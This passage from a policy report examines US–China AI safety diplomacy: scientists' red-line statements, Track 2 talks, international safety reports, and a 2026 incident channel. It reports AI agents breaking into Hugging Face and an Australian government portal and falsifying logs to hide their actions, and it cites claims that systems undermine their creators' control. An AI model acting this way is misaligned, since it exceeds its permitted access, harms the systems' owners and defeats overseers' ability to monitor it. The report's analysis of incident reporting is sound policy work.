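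| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety assurance from developers, and money for independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory testing and monitoring, red lines that others can verify, and AI designed to be safe from the start |

The group's demands became more concrete when it turned to enforcement. Under the Venice proposal, whose text appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines, and countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. In Shanghai the signatories went further and said that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

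Nearly half of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement work at Chinese institutions. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, participants took their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers report that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but they describe no similar session with American officials. Yaqi Li's 2026 prize essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, reports a fifth meeting in London but mentions no statement from it.

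### Track 2 talks between Americans and Chinese

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua have held Track 2 talks on AI and national security since October 2019. Li counts twelve rounds, which continued through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Two private foundations pay for them, so neither government can end them by cutting funding, though either could stop its citizens from attending.

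In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) gives a Chinese view of talks like these. She writes that they cover loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks, terminology and confidence-building measures, which make rivals less likely to misread each other. She has seen similar worries among experts on both sides, whatever their politics. That is one participant's impression, and people who agree to attend such talks are probably more worried than their colleagues at home.

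The most tangible product is a glossary, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. It lists American and Chinese definitions of the same AI terms side by side without merging them. A diplomat drafting an agreement could use it to spot terms that would commit the two governments to different things.

On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. They compared how each country regulates frontier AI and discussed international coordination. This is close to what Sheehan calls AI safety in parallel, since neither side has to accept the other's rules to learn from them. Li, who has held research posts at Fudan, cites the workshop as evidence that research ties grew while official ones withered. One workshop is weak evidence of growth, and Li wrote before the two governments opened their own AI dialogue in September.

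### Three reports and their authors

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the best-known scientific body that advises governments, has them approve its summaries line by line. None of the three international reports on AI goes through this kind of approval.

| | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest work | Second edition, February 2026 | Second edition, July 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026, and a brief in September |
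| Who chooses the people | Bengio leads the writers, and governments nominate advisers | Singapore's government organises the meeting, and a steering committee reviews the draft | The UN General Assembly appoints 40 members |
| What happens to disagreement | The writers decide which comments to accept | The text keeps to points of broad consensus | Members need not endorse every point |
| What it leaves out | Policy recommendations | Research on AI policy | Policy prescriptions |

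The International AI Safety Report gives governments the least control over the text. The experts they nominate offer only technical feedback, and no government can veto a sentence. Bengio and colleagues often set out rival possibilities when they are uncertain. They write, for example, that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. A minister can't tell from this which experts hold which view. The 2026 edition dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on frontier risks.

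The 2026 International AI Safety Report does not list the United States among the countries that nominated advisers, although the 2025 edition did. Bengio said that the American government commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The lack of American backing did not make the report less accurate, but it made it less useful as common ground between the United States and China.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda. The draft went to the steering committee and to every participant in a two-day meeting in May, then through several rounds of revision. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, who all wrote as individuals.

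This text is fairly blunt for a document that keeps only what nearly everyone accepts. It warns that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years". It also treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern and suggests deliberately retraining such models for harm before release, to see how dangerous they could become. Beijing would probably resist hearing this from American officials, because China's AI industry relies heavily on open weights. People from Chinese companies could still put their names to a document that contains it, perhaps because contributors do not have to defend every line.

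The UN panel has the broadest mandate. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). Two Americans and two Chinese sit on it in a personal capacity. Its first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) ranges from farming to children's rights, so frontier risk is only one of its topics. But according to the report, most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so a free assessment that no AI company wrote may be more useful to their officials than to British or American officials.

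The panel's second product was a narrower, quicker brief, published on 21 September 2026, on the agents that had broken into Hugging Face between May and July. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* sets out options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, but doesn't estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control might be. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR and published research, and would have had very little to assess if OpenAI had disclosed nothing.

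The three reports are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee in Singapore. Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng helped write both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Scott Singer, who also helped write the safety report, convenes Track 2 talks. Politicians who hear the same warning from all three bodies are therefore not getting three separate confirmations. But the overlap makes the work faster and keeps the terms consistent.

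### What governments and companies took up

The clearest signs of influence are in other experts' writing. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on incomplete evidence and waiting until it is too late. Five months later the UN panel used the same phrase for the same problem, in a report meant to prepare governments for a UN meeting in Geneva. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge taking their basic structure from the first International AI Safety Report. Xiao used the second edition to choose cyberattacks and biology as the subjects the United States and China should discuss first. None of these documented links changed a law or a company's rules.

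Evidence of influence on diplomacy is weaker. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that talks between Brookings and Tsinghua helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. They cite no document or official's testimony, and they were arguing for more such talks. The claim is still plausible, since the two institutions had been discussing military AI for more than four years by then.

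The incident channel is a more promising case. In May 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander endorsed three steps proposed by Kyle Chan of Brookings: official channels on AI risk, non-binding safety guidelines and limited sharing of incident information. Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* reports that the two governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel by the end of September. Two of Chan's three ideas had become policy within five months. But in the meantime OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and those events would have pushed any government towards an incident channel even without a think tank's advice.

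The origins of a declaration by 22 countries are similarly unclear. They issued it at the UN on the same day as the panel's brief, but they must have settled most of the text beforehand, so the brief can hardly have inspired it. The declaration more closely matches the Shanghai statement of fourteen months earlier, which also proposes an international institution for standards and verification. But OpenAI's leaders had suggested an international AI agency in 2023, and the diplomats could have encountered the idea in many places.

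Companies are easier to check because they publish their rules. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Zhipu then promised in Seoul to publish its thresholds, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement in September. By METR's count, Zhipu had still not published its thresholds in late 2025. It may have internal rules, but the three promises had produced nothing that outsiders could inspect.

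Shanghai AI Laboratory did more. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement, and one session there dealt with early warning thresholds. In July 2025 the laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue and published its framework of red lines and yellow lines with Concordia AI, whose founder also signed the Shanghai statement. This is the strongest circumstantial evidence that a dialogue shaped a developer's practice. But the laboratory could also have borrowed the idea from Western companies. The idea started in industry, where Anthropic published its first thresholds in September 2023, a month before the first dialogue.

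Governments have not taken up some of this work. Li complains that there is no mechanism for getting the glossary's definitions into NIST's work, even though they are more precise than the government's own. He thinks people carry ideas into government better than documents do, and cites Jade Leung, who left GovAI and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. He wants both governments to hire from the Track 2 circle and appoint liaisons to the standards bodies. Such hiring would work in Washington only if officials trusted the people they were hiring.

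Better reports may also fail because lack of knowledge is not the main problem. Casper and Mindermann write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that new methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. The UN panel likewise concluded that OpenAI's agents got as far as they did partly because people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Governments also have other priorities. In the consultations for the Geneva meeting, they were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

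### Are the participants free to speak?

Chinese institutions in these talks are closer to the state than their Western counterparts. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement, for example, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has direct government ties. Li, who favours the talks, acknowledges that Western researchers cannot always tell a Chinese colleague's own analysis from the government's message. Travel limits make this harder, because those who attend meetings abroad may be the people officials trust to say the right thing.

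The usual reply is that closeness to the state is useful because an academic whom Beijing trusts can pass warnings to officials. An academic without that access can speak freely but change nothing. If Beijing did vet the Shanghai statement, Chinese officials were willing to let their experts say publicly that AI systems already undermine human control, which would be worth knowing. The reply is weaker when American participants need candid information, for instance about how Chinese companies really test their models. Western participants are also constrained, since company researchers who sign statements still work for employers with products to sell.

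### Do the right people attend?

No signatory on the four lists gave OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an employer. Anthropic's Sam Bowman signed in Venice and Shanghai, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun each had a signatory at one or more meetings. The rest were mostly professors, who have no power to delay a dangerous model.

The Singapore meeting partly answers this, because its contributors came from most of the leading American companies and several large Chinese ones. But DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and xAI are not on the list of contributors. Neither is CAISI, although the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes all had staff there. Employees also cannot commit their company's management, and the Zhipu case shows that this is true even of a chief executive.

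Critics in Washington could add that the participants are self-selecting. Foundations that already see AI safety as a common cause pay for most of the American side, and Li notes that the analysts who brief Congress on competition with China work largely apart from the people in these dialogues. Consensus among people chosen for their willingness to cooperate is weak evidence of what a sceptical government would accept. Inviting some sceptics would make agreement harder to reach but more informative.

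### Who learns more, and who persuades whom?

A government could use friendly talks to collect information. The statements carry little risk because they contain no test questions or training methods, and Bucknall and colleagues rate work on shared protocols as the safest kind of cooperation. Informal conversation is harder to control, though both sides can benefit from it. Li urges Congress to treat the talks as a source of intelligence, and calls the Brookings dialogue the main way for American researchers to see how Chinese thinking on AI governance is changing. Chinese officials could use the same argument to justify or restrict their own side's participation.

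A subtler worry is that unofficial exchanges could be used to shape opinion. In an article that Tsinghua published as Trump's visit to Beijing approached, Xiao calls for a "shift in mindset" in Washington but no corresponding change in Beijing. An American hawk could fairly read it as an attempt to turn concern about safety into pressure against export controls. But a week earlier, MacCarthy, a Georgetown academic, and Schonander, a former American diplomat, had urged talks on the same risks on the grounds that they would serve American interests. An argument that serves China's purposes can still be correct, so officials need to judge it on its merits, which is easier if they have their own technical experts.

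### One word for safety and security

Translation can also hide disagreement in shared statements. The Chinese version of the Venice statement translates "safety" as *anquan*, which also means "security". An English reader may take "AI safety is a global public good" to be about preventing accidents, while a Chinese reader could also take it to include protecting the state, which Beijing has long treated as part of *anquan* online. American officials have recently dropped "safety" from the names of their programmes because they prefer to talk about security and standards.

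The Beijing red lines have a similar weakness in both languages. Engineers can usually tell whether a system has copied itself, but "seek power" and "deceive" need definitions before anyone can test for them. More than two years later, Casper and Mindermann still list "clear, operationalizable red lines" among the things that researchers need to work out. Defenders of the dialogues reply that no group would have started on definitions without a vague agreement first. This is reasonable as long as somebody then writes the definitions. The glossary is a modest example of that work, because it records the differences between the two sides without trying to resolve them.

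## What have governments agreed to, and why not more?

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had promised to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Unlike the scientists in the unofficial dialogues, the officials who made these promises can order agencies to act on them. But the agreement covers AI in only three short sentences, and neither government has published rules for carrying out the promises.

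### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, who objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatched delegations for the talks' drift into politics and trade. Better-matched teams would have helped, but Chinese engineers would probably have arrived with the same instructions about chips. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

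Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides negotiated only its timing and setting, since each already wanted to keep that control for its own reasons. The statement was therefore easy to agree on, but it is weak evidence that either country would accept a limit it did not already want.

Interest in talks revived after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. The company shared Mythos with organisations that wanted to repair their own systems, eventually 150 in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials now had to worry about an American model they could not test, while their American counterparts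 worried about who would build the next model like it.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping frontier AI models away from non-state actors. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is a looser commitment than a protocol.

### One agreement, two names

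On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who runs economic policy, in New York. According to Lim and Kok, Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit, and he and Trump approved a dialogue on AI and an incident channel. The Chinese text is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version, a White House fact sheet.

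| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | SI incidents | AI incidents |

Trump chose the American name because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and he wants all American government documents to use "super intelligence" instead. The White House reported both leaders had agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry did not confirm this and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

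The American text is harder to interpret because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. By that definition, the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was nowhere near superintelligent, so its intrusion would not be an SI incident. The White House almost certainly means AI in general, and the wording will do no harm while both governments treat "superintelligence" and "AI" as synonyms. But an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could use the narrower definition to do so. The American-Chinese glossary of AI terms exists to catch problems like this.

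The leaders also wanted different things from the agreement. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that Xi told him the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". Trump was protecting American companies from new rules, and Xi was asking for an end to American restrictions on Chinese ones. Both could sign a text that added no such rules and left the restrictions in place.

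### Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing and on keeping human judgement in command. He also said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether it was working.

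Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, China. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on both countries to coordinate better against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report doesn't mention the incident channel or a session of the new dialogue. The leaders' conversation may have been the exchange they had promised for November.

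The American account came from a television interview. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human control of military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
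- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The first version is by far the broadest. Some warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about "any" decision could make the navy switch off that mode, while a rule about major operations would not affect it. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

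The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi may well have agreed to it in private, since it fits what he says in public about human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the idea but told VOA that it needs clear rules on which decisions humans must make. Otherwise commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on the machine's recommendations. Approving every recommendation in two seconds would keep a human involved but would not prevent many mistakes.

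On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards and also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He will probably see Xi again at the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which meets near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi is coming, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026) lists the summit's main topics as deregulation, energy security and new technologies. The presidents also have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what follows their trade truce, which expires on 10 January, so AI could easily get only one sentence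 again.

### What an incident channel needs

The September agreement sets no start date for the channel and no rules on which incidents it covers or what the two sides must share. If the portal OpenAI's agent entered in June 2026 had belonged to a Chinese ministry, for example, the agreement would not settle whether the channel covered the incident or what each side had to disclose.

Washington could not have warned Beijing, because OpenAI itself had not yet noticed the break-in. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report some critical incidents to the state. Its clause on loss of control covers only cases that cause death or injury, so that clause would not cover an agent that copies data from a foreign portal.

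The Australian case shows which delays a channel could shorten. The right-hand column of the table uses two invented figures. It assumes that American law gave OpenAI three days to report an incident after discovering it, and that the two governments passed on messages within a day.

| Stage | What happened | With a reporting law and a channel |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI had recorded it | Up to 54 days | Up to 54 days |
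| From then until OpenAI told Australia | 29 days | 3 days |
| From then until Australia's AI safety institute heard | 9 days | 1 day |
| Total | Up to 92 days | Up to 58 days |

The channel alone would have saved about eight days and the law another 26. The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew there was anything to report, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten it. If the law also made companies review their agents' activity every week, the total delay would fall to about 11 days. Even a weekly review could miss something, though, because agents can falsify logs, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did to hide their actions.

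The victim might notice first. Chinese rules in force since late 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. A Chinese ministry that spotted the intruder could therefore have alerted Beijing weeks before OpenAI alerted anyone. The first message on the channel would then be Beijing asking whether the intruder was American. To answer, an American official would have to find out quickly which company was running the agent, or whether a criminal or an American spy agency was responsible. A channel that carries only announcements would be of little use then.

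### Which incidents should count?

Triolo named unauthorised access as the likely trigger for the channel, and Chan named serious harm. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both leaders. The table applies these ideas to four cases, of which only the second has happened.

| Incident | Unauthorised access | Serious harm | Tell the leaders |
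|---|---|---|---|
| An American agent copies files from a Chinese statistics portal | Yes | No | No |
| Agents from one American company break into another | Yes | Unclear | No |
| A Chinese agent shuts down an American hospital by accident | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| An agent enters a nuclear command network and damages nothing | Yes | No | Yes |

The last case shows a weakness in any trigger based on harm. The incident may not have harmed anyone, yet it is the one most likely to make a government think an attack has begun. Harm is also hard to judge in the first hours, when a warning is most useful. A trigger based on access avoids both problems but would produce many more reports. In the second case, it would require the United States to tell China about a break-in involving only American companies. American officials might resist that, although Chinese developers also publish their models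 on Hugging Face and would have reason to ask whether anyone had tampered with them.

Governments could combine the triggers by grading incidents. Minor intrusions could go into a monthly list, serious ones could require a message the same day, and anything near nuclear systems could go straight to the leaders' offices. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the two sides need incident categories, designated contacts and emergency procedures to establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks such a mechanism could work without strategic trust, because both countries know they are vulnerable.

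Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents best, but it could also carry warnings about criminals, whom both governments want to stop. Neither government will report its own spying, so a lack of reports would never prove that nothing had happened.

### Who answers, and why believe them?

Someone also has to read the warnings promptly, which did not happen with OpenAI's email to Australia. Triolo suggests giving this job to dedicated technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators.

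Crisis lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Both sides had the means to talk, but in a crisis Chinese leaders may not want to do so before they have settled their position. A duty engineer can take a technical message without appearing to forgive the other side, so a channel between specialists might work even when ministers will not talk.

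The Chinese engineer would then have to decide whether to believe the message. In the imagined case, the United States could supply:

- the task OpenAI had given the agent;
- the times at which the agent started and stopped;
- the systems it entered and the data it copied;
- proof that OpenAI had shut it down.

A suspicious official in Beijing might reply that an intelligence service could invent all of this, and that a company whose agents falsify logs can't offer its logs as evidence. The speed of the warning may be more convincing. A spy agency is unlikely to report its own break-in before the victim notices, so an early, unprompted warning is good evidence of an accident, and much better evidence than one that arrives after 92 days or after the victim has asked. A government could also build credibility by sending accurate reports of minor incidents over several years.

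The messages could also do harm. If the agent got in through a previously unknown flaw, a full explanation would let Chinese hackers use it against American systems. The United States could say immediately what the agent had reached and wait to explain how it got in until companies had repaired the flaw. But until then, the Chinese ministry would have to fix the flaw without knowing exactly where it was.

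The two militaries, who have more experience, are already trying to agree on something similar. In September they promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Their officials held two days of talks on the subject in Washington in early November, and others met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Work on the memorandum has been slow because of differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An AI channel has no such history of working meetings, and the companies that would have to supply its information are not yet part of the plan. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that this lack of private-sector involvement was a key gap.

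### What should the talks try to achieve?

Under Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", neither country's safety work depends on a deal, so American officials do not have to believe a Chinese promise. He thinks that people in a long technical conversation can soon tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards against it. This gives American analysts some evidence for predicting what China will do. He accepts that his approach may not be enough.

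MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep bargaining out of the talks. They would limit the expert meetings to a short list of technical risks: hacking, weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, China's policy on open-weight models, and Chinese access to American models, and they would not even seek shared norms. Neither side would have to concede anything, so the talks would be hard to derail, but a company in either country could ignore everything its government had learned.

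McGuire, who worked on the White House's National Security Council under Biden, wants more from the talks. In remarks quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, he says they should aim for agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development somewhat and would also put "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities." He would tighten chip controls too, to keep the largest possible American lead, and he believes the two policies are compatible. He argues that if competition pushes both countries to take risks, an agreed limit would remove that pressure, while sharing best practices would not. But China has little reason to accept a limit from a country that is also trying to widen its lead. At a panel discussion reported by VOA, McGuire said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. If so, a wider gap might make Beijing more willing to deal, but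 it might also make Beijing more reckless, as happened with the players who fell behind in the laboratory race game.

Triolo would use the talks to build a crisis-management mechanism, including the red lines that MacCarthy and Schonander consider premature. Events since September have seemed to fit his position better than theirs, because the governments chose an incident channel before exchanging much technical information. The governments have not agreed on any of his red lines except, by Bessent's account, the one on military AI.

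Chinese officials and scholars object to American efforts to keep a technological lead, which none of these Americans would put on the agenda. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously, but it opposes measures that would stop it catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States appears to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage.

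Cui's description is accurate, and Bessent has said much the same. The Chinese case is that the United States wants China's help with dangers created largely by American companies while cutting off the chips that Chinese scientists need for their work, including safety research. A Chinese official might also doubt that Washington's motive is safety when it asks China for restraint but lets American companies carry on. The American reply is that the American lead is itself a safeguard, and Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use. American officials also see no reason to sell advanced chips to a military rival in exchange for safety measures that China ought to want anyway.

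Sheehan argues that China would do a poor job of any safety work it undertook as a concession, because officials who tested models only to obtain chips would have no reason to look hard for dangers. If chips are all that Chinese negotiators want, he thinks the Americans should "walk away". This is a good reason not to trade chips for safety promises, but the complaint that chip controls make Chinese officials less willing to talk at all could still be right.

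### The chip rule and the summit

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced its rule against using foreign data centres to get round chip controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the rule requires licences to ship controlled chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The next day China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met.

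Xi went ahead with the meeting and called for closer coordination on AI safety. In September, the two governments had similarly agreed on the incident channel less than three weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. China has other ways to retaliate. When Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, Beijing responded with controls on rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need, and both sides later shelved their measures. Because China can threaten mineral supplies, it does not have to retaliate by giving up an AI dialogue that it finds useful.

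The Shenzhen meeting went ahead but produced little on AI. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk. She blamed a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and the infighting it had exposed in Washington. The presidents might have said just as little about AI safety without the new rule or the scandal.

Diplomacy has also affected chip policy. CNA cites American press reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. Asked before the trip about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, Trump told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." People who favour strict controls could reasonably conclude that every summit weakens those controls, whatever its agenda.

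Bessent and He Lifeng, who prepared the AI agreement, also run the trade negotiations. Chinese officials may not see Bessent as a neutral partner on safety, because he complained in November that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at a Beijing think tank, said in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Washington had to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced.

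Chip disputes therefore affect how much each side is willing to say in safety talks, even when the two governments keep chips off the agenda. An incident channel should survive such disputes best, because it needs little goodwill and matters most when relations are bad. Exchanges about testing methods are more fragile because they depend on officials choosing to share useful information, and officials whose country has just lost access to chips can attend every meeting without sharing any.

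### Finding the right people

The US agencies with the most relevant expertise are poorly placed for these talks. The Treasury leads the talks but does not test AI models. CAISI does, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Lutnick, was at odds with Treasury Secretary Bessent in November. Bessent could send CAISI's testers to meet the Chinese, but he would need Lutnick's cooperation, and the Chinese would be talking to employees of the department that restricts their access to chips. The NSA knows most about AI and hacking, but its work is largely secret, and in September it signed the accusation of distillation against Chinese companies.

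China has a similar problem. Its diplomats have authority to speak but little technical knowledge, and much of the country's expertise is in companies, universities and state laboratories. In July MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders. He would bring authority but make the meeting more political. Triolo thought sending him would help only if both sides also brought people who understood hacking, AI, intelligence and laboratory work.

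Staff turnover repeatedly forces officials to start again. Chhabra, who led the American team in Geneva, left the White House with Biden. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, had also left by June 2026. The Chinese side could change too, after the Communist Party congress due in 2027. Officials who have met several times can tell whether an odd message is a mistake or a threat, but their successors have to learn this for themselves. Permanent technical staff on the incident channel would help, since they could stay when ministers leave.

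The disputes within Trump's cabinet add to the confusion. Guo told CNA that the Chinese "don't really know who they can talk to". Congress may make this worse once the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, take control in January. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told VOA that Congress could complicate policy towards China through hearings and investigations, although the White House would still make the main decisions.

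### Beyond the two powers

Most countries have no part in these talks, although an American or Chinese AI agent could break into their systems just as easily. Any UN member state can join the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 and which met in Geneva in July 2026. But the dialogue covers only non-military AI and cannot bind anyone. Governments there gave priority to building their own AI capacity, which is sensible for a country with few data centres, but a meeting on that subject will spend little time on how to test a frontier model.

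China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Beijing presents it as a way to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries. These countries have some reason to be interested, since Kenya is the only African member of the network of AI safety institutes. But an organisation based in Shanghai would probably be slow to criticise Chinese companies, and the United States is very unlikely to join. At a G7 meeting in 2026, someone suggested an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. If both plans went ahead, many countries would have to choose between two sets of rules, neither of which covered both China and the United States.

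Trump has rejected global rules on AI altogether. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). He repeated the point to Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, saying he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". One serious argument for his position is that an international body would move slowly, while companies have been rewriting their own thresholds every few months. Another is that it would give a vote over American companies to governments that compete with them or have no AI industry to lose. The United States has already lost one vote heavily, over the UN's scientific panel.

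But Trump doesn't oppose all international arrangements on AI. He approved the incident channel, and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together. He seems to object mainly to institutions in which other countries could outvote the United States.

Britain may have found a more suitable forum in the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", according to his office. Britain will promote the compact at the G20. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 includes both the United States and China, as well as large countries such as India and Brazil that are outside the network of AI safety institutes. It works by consensus, so Trump could block anything he disliked.

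Human oversight should be the easiest part to agree on, because Trump and Xi have both endorsed it in some form. The compact would be more useful if it also stated which decisions a person must make. Independent checks would be the hardest to agree on, because they would require letting outsiders examine American and Chinese models. Disclosing incidents has the best chance of changing what governments do. The United States and China have already accepted the principle between themselves, and Britain could ask them to extend it to other countries. With such an arrangement, Australia would have heard about the Medicare break-in from the American government, though probably only after OpenAI had noticed it.

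## Can safety claims be checked without giving away secrets?

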